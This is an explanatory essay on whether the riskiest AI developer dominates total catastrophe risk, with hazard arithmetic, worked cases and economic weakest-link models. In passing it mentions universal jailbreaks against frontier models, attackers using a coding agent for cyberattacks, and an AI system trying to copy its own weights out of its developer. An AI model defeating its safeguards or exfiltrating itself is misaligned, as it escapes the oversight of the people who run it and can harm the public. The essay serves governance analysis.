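# When the riskiest AI developer dominates total catastrophe risk

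## What is meant by saying that the least careful AI developer sets the risk?

Several companies are building advanced AI, and each runs some chance of causing a catastrophe. People in AI safety and governance often claim that the least careful company sets the risk for everybody. If so, a regulator would do best to concentrate on that company, and precautions by the others would do little to reduce the total risk.

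Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, told a room of AI safety researchers in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) that "for a lot of risks we're only as safe as the least safe model". Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes a related argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It argues that if one developer paused to work on safety while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added this sentence in version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, and has kept it through version 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

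These are not the same claim. People who say that the least careful developer sets the risk may mean any of three things:

1. Weakest link. Overall safety equals the safety of the least safe developer, and nothing that the others do makes any difference.
2. Dominance. Every developer adds something to the total, but the worst one adds nearly all of it. The efforts of the others count, only not for much.
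3. Influence. The worst developer changes how the others behave. They test less or move faster because it does.

Each of these three claims can be true while the other two are false, and each needs different evidence. Checking dominance requires a risk estimate for every company. Influence depends on how companies react to one another, so estimates for a single date can't show whether it exists.

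### Developers, catastrophes and probabilities

A frontier developer is a company whose AI models are among the most capable. In late 2025 Gleave counted three major ones with proprietary models (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), with Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, not far behind. He also pointed to a growing number of strong open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The group was getting larger even though a training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and companies guard their methods more closely than they used to.

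"Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Legislators tend to use a much lower threshold. According to *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души* (2026), a Bulgarian news report that relays a Politico story, a leaked draft bill by Anthropic would let the US government act against a model that creates a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The choice of threshold could change which developer counts as the riskiest. A modest model with poor safeguards might be capable enough for a billion-dollar cyberattack but far too weak to threaten civilization. The arithmetic works with either threshold, provided that it is the same for every developer.

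A developer's risk is the probability that its AI causes a catastrophe within a stated period, usually written p₁ for developer 1, p₂ for developer 2, and so on. The period matters because a constant risk of 1 percent a year, independent from year to year, comes to 9.6 percent over ten years. A developer's risk also depends on which events count toward it. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers to consider the theft of a model as well as the use of their products, and on that approach harm done with a stolen copy counts toward the risk of the company that trained it.

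Total risk is the probability that at least one developer causes a catastrophe in the period. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The probabilities in the worked examples are illustrative. They show how the arithmetic works and are not estimates for any real company.

Adding up risks also requires judging whether they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Two ordinary dice are independent. If you throw both, the chance of at least one six is 11 in 36, or about 31 percent. That is a little less than twice one in six, because a double six counts only once. If a hidden mechanism made the second die copy the first, each die would still show a six one time in six, but the chance of at least one six would fall to one in six, so the second die would add no risk. Two AI companies that rely on the same flawed safety method would be closer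 to the copying dice.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with some fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build the systems. That is a fair objection to a fixed number, but p describes the danger given what a developer does now, so it changes when the developer changes its testing or safeguards.

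### Misuse and loss of control

An AI catastrophe could happen in at least two ways, and the slogan fits one better than the other. Misuse means somebody with bad intentions uses an AI system to do harm. Loss of control means the system itself does something harmful that its developer did not intend and cannot stop. The usual worry behind loss of control is misalignment, which Gleave defines as a system autonomously pursuing goals different from those its developer or the broader society meant to give it.

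Amodei lists different precautions against misuse and loss of control. For misuse, they are the safeguards developers put in place and the way they test them. For loss of control, they are careful training, the ability to look inside a model and see what it is doing, and a developer's willingness (or legal duty) to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A company might do well at one set of precautions and badly at the other, so the least careful developer may be different for each kind of risk.

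Gleave has a further category, destabilization, for cases where individual AI systems behave more or less as they should but millions of them together still do damage. Such harm is hard to attribute to any single developer, so a calculation based on each developer's separate risk leaves it out.

### The three readings in numbers

Take four developers. Developer 1 has a risk of 10 percent over the period and the other three have 1 percent each.

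On the weakest-link reading, total risk equals the largest of the four developers' risks, 10 percent. The total would stay at 10 percent even if developers 2, 3 and 4 became perfectly safe or nearly ten times as dangerous.

If any of the four can cause the catastrophe and their risks are independent, total risk is about 12.7 percent (one minus the chance that all four avoid it). Developer 1 accounts for a little under four fifths of that. A reasonable threshold for "nearly all" is nine tenths, so developer 1 does not dominate, even though it is ten times as dangerous as any of its competitors.

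Influence involves a change over time. Suppose developer 1 starts releasing models after a week of testing, and the others, afraid of losing customers, cut their own testing until each carries a risk of 3 percent. Total risk rises to about 18 percent. Developer 1's own risk is still 10 percent, but its share of the total has fallen to a little over half. Strong influence therefore reduces dominance, because the more a careless developer leads the others to cut testing, the smaller the share of the danger that comes from its own models. An analyst who added up the risks would report that the other three companies together now contribute nearly as much risk as developer 1, while someone who asked why the danger had grown would name developer 1. Both would be right, though they might well recommend different things.

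A company whose models are too weak to cause a catastrophe may still push stronger competitors to hurry if those models are cheap enough to take customers from them.

### Gleave's claim is about the weakest link

Gleave's reason was that, in situations like misuse, bad actors will gravitate to the most vulnerable model. A group that wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it. If four companies refuse and a fifth does not, the group goes to the fifth, and better safeguards at the first four make no difference. This is the weakest-link reading, and it depends on bad actors being able to choose which model they use.

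He limited the claim to "a lot of risks", with misuse as the leading case. FAR.AI left out that qualification when it summarized the talk, writing that "we're only as safe as the least safe model", and so turned a remark about one class of risks into a general law. The mechanism doesn't apply to loss of control. Nobody looks for a model that will escape its developer's control, and a misaligned system at one company is no less dangerous because a competitor has a worse one.

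Gleave also counted only models above some absolute threshold of dangerous capability, and he wanted all of them to be safe. He allowed that the threshold may rise as society becomes more resilient, but not just because somebody has released a more capable model. The least safe model is therefore the least safe among those that can do serious harm. A small model without safeguards does not count if it is too limited to help anyone build a weapon.

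One of the incidents in his own talk fits the mechanism poorly. Anthropic had found a group, which it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using its coding agent Claude Code to attack 30 targets, including financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Attackers could by then download capable open-weight models and run them unmonitored, but this group still chose the product of a company that monitors for abuse, presumably because it was better at the job. This is only one case, and a biased one, because Anthropic looks for such misuse and publishes what it finds, while hardly anyone can see what people do with a downloaded model. Still, it suggests that attackers weigh a model's ability against its resistance to misuse, rather than simply choosing the least resistant model.

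The difference in resistance may also be smaller than it looks. Gleave reported that his team found universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any question) for both Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 within a week or two of starting. He still thought the safeguards made attacks meaningfully harder.

His advice follows from the weakest-link reading. If the least careful developer sets the risk, safety methods must reach developers who would not otherwise bother with them. He therefore argued that researchers should turn their methods into best practices and make them so useful that everyone wants them. His example was RLHF, which trains a model on human ratings of its answers. No law requires it, but a developer that went without it would be at a disadvantage.

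### Anthropic's claim is about influence

Anthropic wrote its sentence to explain why it was giving up a promise. As GovAI describes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment, no matter what competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, citing a collective action problem. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulation.

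Anthropic's policy does not support reading this as the weakest-link claim. In the same passage, Anthropic states that the overall level of risk depends on the actions of "multiple AI developers, not just one", which is closer to a sum than to a minimum. PC Gamer, in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, took Anthropic to be saying that it is "futile being the only AI outfit explicitly committed to safety", but a company that believed this would have little reason to list the precautions it means to take whatever others do.

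Anthropic claims that if a careful company paused alone, developers with weak protections could then set the pace of the field, and the careful company could lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The second effect would matter even if no competitor changed its behaviour, because the world would lose whatever the careful company had been contributing. Anthropic says that this "could" happen and that the situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is plausible, but it comes from a company with a commercial interest in not pausing, and the passage offers no evidence of how competitors would respond.

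Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. A developer can evidently delay alone, but a six-week delay is little evidence about a pause long enough for competitors to take the lead.

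A careful developer can also raise the standards of others. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but also describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company's practices spread to its competitors. His main example is recruitment. When candidates chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He says that after a few did so, those companies became much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own strategy and gives no figures, but the mechanism is believable. Anthropic's policy includes a small formal version of this, a commitment to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if Anthropic can do so at similar cost.

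Amodei concedes that the upward pull is stronger when the careful company leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself in order to set a good example. He considers the safety standard at the top of that race still woefully inadequate. If he is right about the racing, a company can set the pace just by being in front, even if it is not the least careful.

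## How do unequal risks from several developers add up?

Whether one developer dominates total risk depends partly on arithmetic. In the simplest case, every developer keeps its methods fixed for the period, any of them can cause a catastrophe on its own, and their risks are independent. Real companies may break these assumptions, but this case is enough to show how much riskier than the others a developer has to be to dominate.

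### The formula for total risk

It is easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. Developer 1 avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − p₁, and developer 2 with probability 1 − p₂. Because the two are independent, the chance that both avoid it is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Each further developer contributes one more factor, and subtracting the product from one gives the total risk for n developers:

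total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Medical statisticians use this standard rule for patients who face several possible causes of failure, known as competing risks. For example, *Penalized Cause-Specific Hazard Regression under Competing Risks* (2026) multiplies the chances of surviving each cause, explicitly assuming that the causes are independent. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, apply the same rule to existential threats, since humanity must avoid all of them to survive.

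They also found that people handle the rule badly. In their first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks to humanity to minimize the chance that any of the disasters happened. On average, participants spread the money more evenly than they should have and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The task involved spending rather than estimating total risk, but the result is still a reason not to trust intuition here.

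With two developers, the formula for total risk multiplies out to p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The last term is the chance that both cause a catastrophe, which plain addition counts twice. Total risk therefore can't exceed the sum of the separate risks. It also can't fall below the largest of them, because each additional developer is another possible source of catastrophe.

The double counting matters less when the risks are small. The LessWrong essay *marginal risk is bs* considers ten companies that each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, and adds these increases to get 10 percent. The exact figure is 9.6 percent, so adding introduces little error.

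Both limits hold even when the risks are not independent. If a developer could fail only when every riskier developer failed too, total risk would equal the largest single risk, as with the die that copies another. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a case like this, in which all developers face the same unknown danger threshold and only the least restrained developer determines the chance of crossing it. If no two developers could fail in the same period, total risk would equal the sum of their risks. Independent risks give a total between these limits, very near the sum when the risks are small.

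### Hazards add exactly

A product is awkward for comparing developers, because it is not obvious how much of the result to attribute to each factor. Logarithms turn products into sums. Define a developer's hazard as h = −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Taking the logarithm of the formula above then gives

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ and total risk = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the hazard of the whole group.

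Hazard is the danger that accumulates as hazard rates add up over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI down, uses a monthly hazard rate, which measures how likely a catastrophe is at a given moment if none has happened yet. A rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a hazard of 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Hazards also add across companies if the companies are independent. *On competing risk and degradation processes* gives the engineering version, for a machine that stops as soon as any one of its parts fails. The parts' hazards add if the parts fail independently, but not otherwise.

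For small risks, hazard and probability are nearly equal. A probability of 1 percent corresponds to a hazard of 0.01005, and 10 percent corresponds to 0.105. As risk increases, the hazard exceeds the probability by a growing margin. A probability of 50 percent corresponds to a hazard of 0.69, and 90 percent corresponds to 2.3. The hazard grows without limit as the probability approaches 100 percent.

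Some forecasters take risks of this size seriously. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an example with three frontier companies and a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed. If the three companies were equally dangerous and independent, each would carry a 37 percent risk. Adding those probabilities gives 111 percent, which is impossible. The hazards are 0.46 each and add to 1.39, which converts back to 75 percent.

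One of the group's proposals is to limit the risk that each company may incur, for example to 1 percent a month. A company at that limit would carry a risk of about 11 percent over a year. Three such companies would together carry about 30 percent, and six a little over 50 percent. A limit on each company therefore limits the total only if the number of companies is limited too. Gan instead sets a ceiling for the whole industry of 4.92 percent a month, which leaves each of three companies about 1.6 percent.

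A developer's hazard share is its hazard divided by H, so the shares add to 100 percent. If the developers' hazard rates stay in the same proportion throughout the period, a developer's hazard share is the chance that the first catastrophe, if there is one, comes from that developer. For example, if the worst developer has a 90 percent share, it would be the source in nine cases out of ten.

### Three groups of six developers

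Cases A, B and C each have six developers. In A and B, the riskiest developer has a 10 percent risk, and the two cases differ only in the risks of the other five. In C, all six developers are equally risky.

| | Worst developer | Each of the other five | The other five together | Total risk | Worst developer's hazard share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10.4% | 95% |
| Case B | 10% | 3% | 14.1% | 22.7% | 41% |
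| Case C | 4% | 4% | 18.5% | 21.7% | 17% |

Case A fits the slogan. The worst developer has about a hundred times the hazard of any other, and the remaining five together add less than half a percentage point to the total, so the worst developer's risk alone is close to the group's total risk.

In case B, the five other developers, each at a moderate 3 percent, together carry more risk than the worst developer, even though it is more than three times as risky as any one of them. If a catastrophe happened in this group, the odds would be about three to two that one of the five more careful companies caused it. The worst developer stops accounting for most of the risk once the others reach about 2.1 percent each.

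Case C has no single worst developer. No company's risk exceeds 4 percent, less than half that of the reckless company in case B, yet the total is only one percentage point lower than in case B. An observer who knew only the total could not tell whether the group contained one reckless company or six mediocre ones.

### How much worse must the worst developer be?

Let a be the average hazard of the other n − 1 developers, so that together they have a hazard of (n − 1)a. The worst developer reaches a 90 percent share when

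h₁ / (h₁ + (n − 1)a) ≥ 0.9

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the h₁ terms gives 0.1h₁ ≥ 0.9(n − 1)a, or

h₁ ≥ 9(n − 1)a

For the worst developer to account for at least 90% of the total hazard, its hazard must be at least nine times that of all the others combined. With two developers, that is nine times the other's hazard. With four developers, it is 27 times the average of the others, with six it is 45 times, and with ten it is 81 times.

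A ratio of 45 requires a very large gap between the worst developer and the others. If the worst of six developers has a risk of 10 percent, the other five must average about 0.23 percent. If the worst is at 1 percent, they must average about one chance in 4,500. The 90 percent threshold is a choice, and a lower one requires a smaller ratio. For the worst of six to carry half of the hazard, it needs five times the average of the others. The ratio in Case B is only about 3.5, so its worst developer carries less than half.

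Because only the average of the others' hazards matters, it makes no difference whether their hazard is spread evenly or sits mostly with one of them. If the second-worst developer has more than a ninth of the worst one's hazard, the worst developer does not dominate, however safe the rest are. You can therefore rule out dominance by looking at only two developers, but to establish it you have to know something about all of them.

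The condition also gets harder to meet as companies enter the field. In case A the gap is about a hundredfold, but if newcomers joined at 0.1 percent each, the worst developer's share would drop below 90 percent once it had twelve competitors, even if no developer became less careful.

A small group of reckless developers can dominate the total risk even when no single developer does. Suppose case A had two reckless developers at 10 percent and four careful ones at 0.1 percent. Each reckless developer would carry about 49 percent of the hazard, so neither would dominate alone. Together they would carry 98 percent, and the four careful developers would matter as little as before. Someone who says that "the worst developer" sets the risk may mean that a small reckless group does, and the same arithmetic applies if you treat that group as one developer.

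### The case that favours the slogan

So far the other developers have been about equally safe, which works against dominance, because many similar risks pile up. Suppose instead that safety differs by a constant factor all the way down, so that each developer has 1/f of the hazard of the next worse one. The group's hazard is then

H = h₁(1 + 1/f + 1/f² + …)

The sum in brackets is a geometric series that stays below 1/(1 − 1/f) for any number of developers. The riskiest developer's share of the total risk therefore stays above 1 − 1/f and approaches that figure as the number of developers grows.

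Here f is the ratio of each developer's hazard to that of the next safer one. With f = 10, the worst developer accounts for 90 percent of the total hazard, and adding even safer developers hardly changes that. If the worst has a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the next has about 1 percent and the one after that 0.1 percent. The worst developer's share is about 80 percent with f = 5 and only about 50 percent with f = 2. With six developers and f = 2, the safest is 32 times as safe as the worst, but the worst still accounts for barely half of the total.

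The worst developer's share of the total risk depends almost entirely on the gap between it and the next one or two. A factor of ten at every step would make the safest of six developers 100,000 times as safe as the worst, but the worst can dominate without such an extreme spread. If the second developer had a tenth of the worst one's hazard and the other four each had a hundredth, the worst would still have 88 percent of the total.

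Such gaps could arise because a developer's risk may be roughly the product of several factors, such as how dangerous its models are, how well it tests them and how well it guards them. A company about 2.2 times as bad as the next on each of three factors would then be more than ten times as hazardous overall. But this requires the same company to be worse on all three. If the company with the most dangerous models also does the most testing, the factors partly cancel, and the risks are closer together than the differences in any single practice would suggest. Which pattern is more common can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

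### A misleading sign of dominance

In case A, total risk is close to the riskiest developer's own risk. This is a good sign that the developer dominates the total, because all the risks in this case are small, but it is unreliable when risks are high.

Suppose one developer has a risk of 90 percent and five others have 50 percent each. Total risk is 99.7 percent. The worst developer does not dominate, even though its own risk is nine tenths of the total and so appears to just meet the threshold. The other five alone would produce a total risk of 96.9 percent. The worst developer's hazard is 2.30 and the other five hazards add up to 3.47, so the worst developer's share of the total hazard is about 40 percent, nearly the same as in case B.

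The totals bunch together because probability cannot go above 100 percent. Once a catastrophe is very likely, adding or removing almost any one developer changes the total only slightly, which makes that developer look unimportant. By that reasoning, you could dismiss even the worst developer, since the total without it is still nearly 97 percent.

Differences in percentage points mislead for the same reason. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the first chance by 5 points, to 9 percent, does more good than raising the second by 40 points, to 80 percent. The first change brings the chance of surviving both to 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent), while the second brings it to only 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent). Comparing hazards gives the correct order directly, since the first change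 removes 0.81 and the second 0.69.

Comparing the developers' probabilities directly introduces little error when the risks are a few percent. If they are in the tens of percent, it is better to calculate hazard shares before judging which developer dominates.

### Careless per attempt or dangerous overall?

The formula uses each developer's hazard over the whole period, whereas carelessness usually describes how a company carries out each activity, such as training or releasing a model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws the distinction that lawyers and economists use for accidents. A driver's care level is how cautiously he drives each mile, and his activity level is how many miles he drives. A cautious driver who is on the road all day may well cause more accidents than a reckless one who drives only on Sundays.

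If each attempt by a developer carries about the same hazard, its total hazard is the hazard per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. Suppose a careless company accepts a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe in each training run and makes ten runs. Its total risk is about 1 percent. A more careful competitor accepts a 0.01 percent chance per run but makes 200 runs, so its total risk is about 2 percent. The careful company has twice the hazard because it makes twenty times as many runs but is only ten times safer on each.

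So the company with the least careful testing may not be the one whose hazards add up to the most. It is the same company only if differences in care are larger than differences in activity. A company with many times the computing power of a small competitor may run many times as many experiments, which could make its total risk higher even if it tests more carefully.

What counts as an attempt is unclear. Gan separates two sources of danger. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability the developer gains. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up month by month. A company that stopped training would add no more step hazard, but its existing models would go on adding state hazard. Counting only training runs would therefore miss the state hazard, which is most of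 the danger from a company that trains rarely and keeps its models in use for years.

The same difference affects how to read a safety limit. To show how enormous a 1 percent risk is, AI Futures Project compares its example of 1 percent per company per month with the American aviation regulator's limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. But the units also differ. A limit per flight-hour lets the total risk grow with the amount of flying, while a monthly limit on a company covers everything the company does that month, so a company that doubles its training runs has to halve the risk of each run.

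Multiplying the risk per attempt by the number of attempts assumes that a developer learns nothing from earlier attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, considers the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n AI subsystems with equal, independent risks and rejects it as naive, partly because developers react to failed attempts. If they caught a system competently trying to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company, they would probably watch all similar systems more closely. Similarly, a company that makes 200 training runs may have an alarming failure in the tenth and make the other 190 safer, which would make its total risk lower than multiplication suggests. This helps only if the early failures are survivable and visible, because a developer can't respond in time to a flaw that stays hidden until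 it causes a catastrophe.

Whether a new company raises total risk also depends on exposure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies racing to develop AI. Its main version fixes the industry's hazard at a given research effort and divides it equally among the companies, so an extra company adds no hazard just by existing. When Gan instead gives each company's frontier a fixed hazard of its own, total risk rises with the number of companies in the cases he calculates, even though each may devote a smaller share of its computing power to research. Training probably fits the second version better, because every frontier company repeats the dangerous step of building a more capable model. The use of models may fit the first, because customers who switch companies take their exposure with them. Total risk then rises or falls depending on which company's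 models are safer to use.

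## When is everyone only as safe as the least safe developer?

Under the weakest-link rule, total risk depends only on the least safe developer, so extra care by any other developer does not reduce it. When hazards add up instead, any developer that becomes more careful lowers total risk at least a little. Economists have studied the weakest-link rule since the 1980s, using dykes, city walls and computer networks as examples, and their work helps show which AI harms could follow it.

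### Sum, minimum and maximum

A public good, such as flood protection, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of the members' contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer compared this rule with two others. Under the weakest-link rule the amount equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest.

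His example of a weakest link, as Brooks recounts in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, was a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, and the whole island floods once the sea rises above the lowest one. If the dykes are 2, 3 and 4 metres high, the island is safe up to 2 metres. Raising the 4-metre dyke to 6 metres makes no difference. Raising the 2-metre dyke by a metre protects everyone against another metre of water, but a second metre would do nothing, because the next-lowest dyke is only 3 metres high.

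If AI safety followed this rule, improving the worst developer would help only until it caught up with the second worst, and the others could become as unsafe as the worst without putting anyone in more danger.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's rules, which Varian calls total effort, weakest link and best shot, to computer systems whose reliability depends on the work of several people. He illustrates them with the defence of a city. Total effort applies if the strength of a single wall depends on all the work that went into it. Weakest link applies if the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb over the lowest point. Best shot applies if the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

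In Varian's model, each person weighs the benefit of a reliable system against the cost of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by working harder than the least diligent member, so the others match that member's effort. The person with the least to gain relative to the cost therefore sets reliability for everyone. When costs differ, adding people makes the system less reliable, because each newcomer may be the new weakest link. For example, if each developer's safety level were a random number between 0 and 10, the lowest of three would average 2.5 and the lowest of nine would average 1. Under total effort, adding people makes the system more reliable.

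The rule also affects which kind of legal liability works. Under strict liability, whoever causes a failure compensates the others, however careful they were. Varian finds that this can work under total effort, where one person may efficiently do all the work, but not in general under the weakest-link rule. A weakest-link system needs effort from everyone, and people who expect full compensation have no reason to make any. Such a system needs a standard of due care instead, under which only those who fall below the standard owe damages.

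Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link situations. If you expect all your neighbours to build high dykes, you will want to build one too, because a low one would let the whole island flood, including your own land. But if you expect even one neighbour to build a low dyke, you might as well save your money, so the islanders can also all settle on low dykes. The blog post *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) reports that people in experiments usually end up with the worse outcome. This is a reason to doubt that careful AI developers would stay careful if they believed the weakest-link rule applied and expected one competitor to be reckless.

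Brooks objects that Anarchia doesn't fit the theory well. A landowner who distrusts his neighbour can build a dyke around his whole property, including the inland side. On a square island shared by two people, this takes 50% more dyke, but the owner then stays dry however low his neighbour's dyke is. AI developers may have no such option. A company can't shield its own customers from a pandemic started with a competitor's model. The nearest equivalent to an inland dyke is general protection, such as vaccines or better computer security, and governments would have to provide much of it.

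### When one failure is enough

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010) note in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* that in many networks, such as computer networks, power grids and oil pipelines, the failure of any one component may disable the whole. The same is true of AI developers if a catastrophe caused by any one of them is a catastrophe for everybody. Even then, developers other than the least safe one may still matter.

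If the sea rises equally high all around an island, it comes in over the lowest dyke, and the height of the others doesn't matter. Now suppose all the dykes are high enough but may have hidden defects. One collapse is still enough to flood the island, but the risks from each section add up. If each of three sections has an independent 1 percent chance of collapsing, the island has a 2.97 percent chance of flooding, and repairing any of the three lowers that chance.

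Total safety therefore equals the safety of the least safe developer only if one failure is fatal and one of two further conditions holds. Either a single threat tests every developer at once, as a flood tests every part of a levee, or someone searches for the weakest developer, as an enemy searches for the lowest point in a city wall. Neither condition holds if developers simply have their own separate accidents.

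Summed hazards also differ from Hirshleifer's sum, in which one member's large contribution can make up for another's small one. A very safe AI developer can't make up for a reckless one, because the most it can do is reduce its own hazard to zero. Summed hazards therefore lie somewhere between Hirshleifer's sum and his minimum, since every developer's care matters but can't replace another's.

### How summed hazards turn into a minimum

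How close summed hazards come to the minimum depends on how strongly a developer's hazard responds to its safety level. Let s be a developer's safety level on some scale, and suppose its hazard is

h = e^(−ks)

where k is a positive number. Each extra point of safety then divides the hazard by e^k. If k is 0.69, a point halves the hazard, and if k is 2.3, it cuts the hazard to a tenth.

For n developers, define the equivalent safety level S as the level at which a single developer would carry the hazard of the whole group. This means that e^(−kS) = H, or

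S = −(1/k) ln(e^(−ks₁) + e^(−ks₂) + … + e^(−ksₙ))

Let developer 1 be the least safe. The group's hazard is at least as large as developer 1's, and at most n times as large, since no other developer has a larger one:

e^(−ks₁) ≤ H ≤ n e^(−ks₁)

Taking logarithms and dividing by −k, which reverses the inequalities, gives

s₁ − (ln n)/k ≤ S ≤ s₁

The equivalent safety level S therefore lies between the minimum minus (ln n)/k and the minimum itself. As k grows, S approaches the minimum. The weakest-link rule is the limiting case in which small differences in safety produce huge differences in hazard.

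The application to AI developers is original, but the bound behind it is standard. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) proves it for the maximum with the same short argument. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states it with a "temperature" that corresponds to 1/k, and notes that the function approaches the maximum as the temperature falls to zero. In security research, *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) models an attacker who enters a system through its least protected part, and replaces the minimum with the expression for S because the analysis requires a smooth function. That expression is an approximation to the minimum in the security model, whereas for independent AI developers it is the intended model and the minimum is the approximation.

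Take six developers, the worst at safety level 3 and the other five at level 4. The weakest-link rule puts the group at 3.

| One point of safety divides hazard by | Lowest possible S | Actual S | Worst developer's hazard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.19 | 29% |
| 10 | 2.22 | 2.82 | 67% |
| 100 | 2.61 | 2.99 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2.74 | 3.00 | 99.5% |

If each point of safety only halves the hazard, the group is almost two points less safe than its least safe developer, and the other five developers together account for most of the hazard. The least safe developer reaches the 90 percent threshold for dominance when each point divides the hazard by 45. When each point divides it by 100, the group is almost exactly as safe as that developer.

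S is never above the minimum, and the group is less safe than its least safe member whenever anyone else adds hazard. "Only as safe as the least safe" therefore slightly overstates the group's safety, and it understates how much the other developers can contribute. A small improvement by one developer raises S by that improvement multiplied by the developer's hazard share. In the row where a point divides the hazard by ten, the worst developer has a 67 percent share and each of the others has about 7 percent. Improving the worst by a tenth of a point therefore raises S by about 0.07, while the same improvement in one of the others raises it by about 0.007. Under the weakest-link rule, these gains would be 0.1 and zero.

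The rule is least accurate once the worst developer has caught up with the others. If all six are at level 4 and each point changes hazard by a factor of ten, the minimum is 4 but S is 3.22, because six equal developers have six times the hazard of one. A large k makes the gap between S and the minimum small on the safety scale, but the group still has six times the hazard of a single developer. The minimum gives a good estimate of total hazard only when one developer is clearly worse than the rest.

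Nobody has measured k for AI developers. A ranking of companies by their safety practices can show which is worst, but not whether a better grade halves the hazard or divides it by 100, so people who agree on the entire ranking could still disagree about whether the worst company dominates total risk.

Economists have worked with intermediate rules of this kind. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, study "weaker-link" goods, for which every contribution counts but the smallest count most. In a simple version, two contributions x and y combine to

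(xʳ + yʳ)^(1/r)

with r below zero. Contributions of 1 and 4 combine to 0.8 if r is −1 and to just under 1, the minimum, if r is −5. This is the formula for S in another form, with r equal to −k and each safety level equal to the logarithm of a contribution. Cornes and Hartley show that people who choose their own contributions to such a good have only one stable outcome, whereas under a strict minimum they have a whole range of outcomes. As the rule approaches the minimum, that one outcome settles on a point within the range, but typically not on the point that would be best for everybody. Their result gives a theoretical reason, besides the experiments, to doubt Hirshleifer's optimism.

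Hirshleifer's (1985) *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a diagram in his original paper, describes rules that fall between the sum and the minimum. These rules rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give them decreasing weights. If all the weights are one, the result is the ordinary sum, and if only the smallest contribution has any weight, the result is the minimum. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, dykes of 2, 3 and 4 metres would count as 4.5 metres.

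### Attackers who can choose their model

Misuse is the AI harm most likely to follow the weakest-link rule, because attackers look for the least safe model. Gleave's statement about the least safe model depends on this assumption.

*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) distinguishes two computer security games. In the weakest-link game, a breach at the least protected point harms everyone. In the weakest-target game, the attacker picks the least protected computer and the rest are unharmed. AI misuse combines the two, because the attacker picks the least protected model but the harm may fall on everyone.

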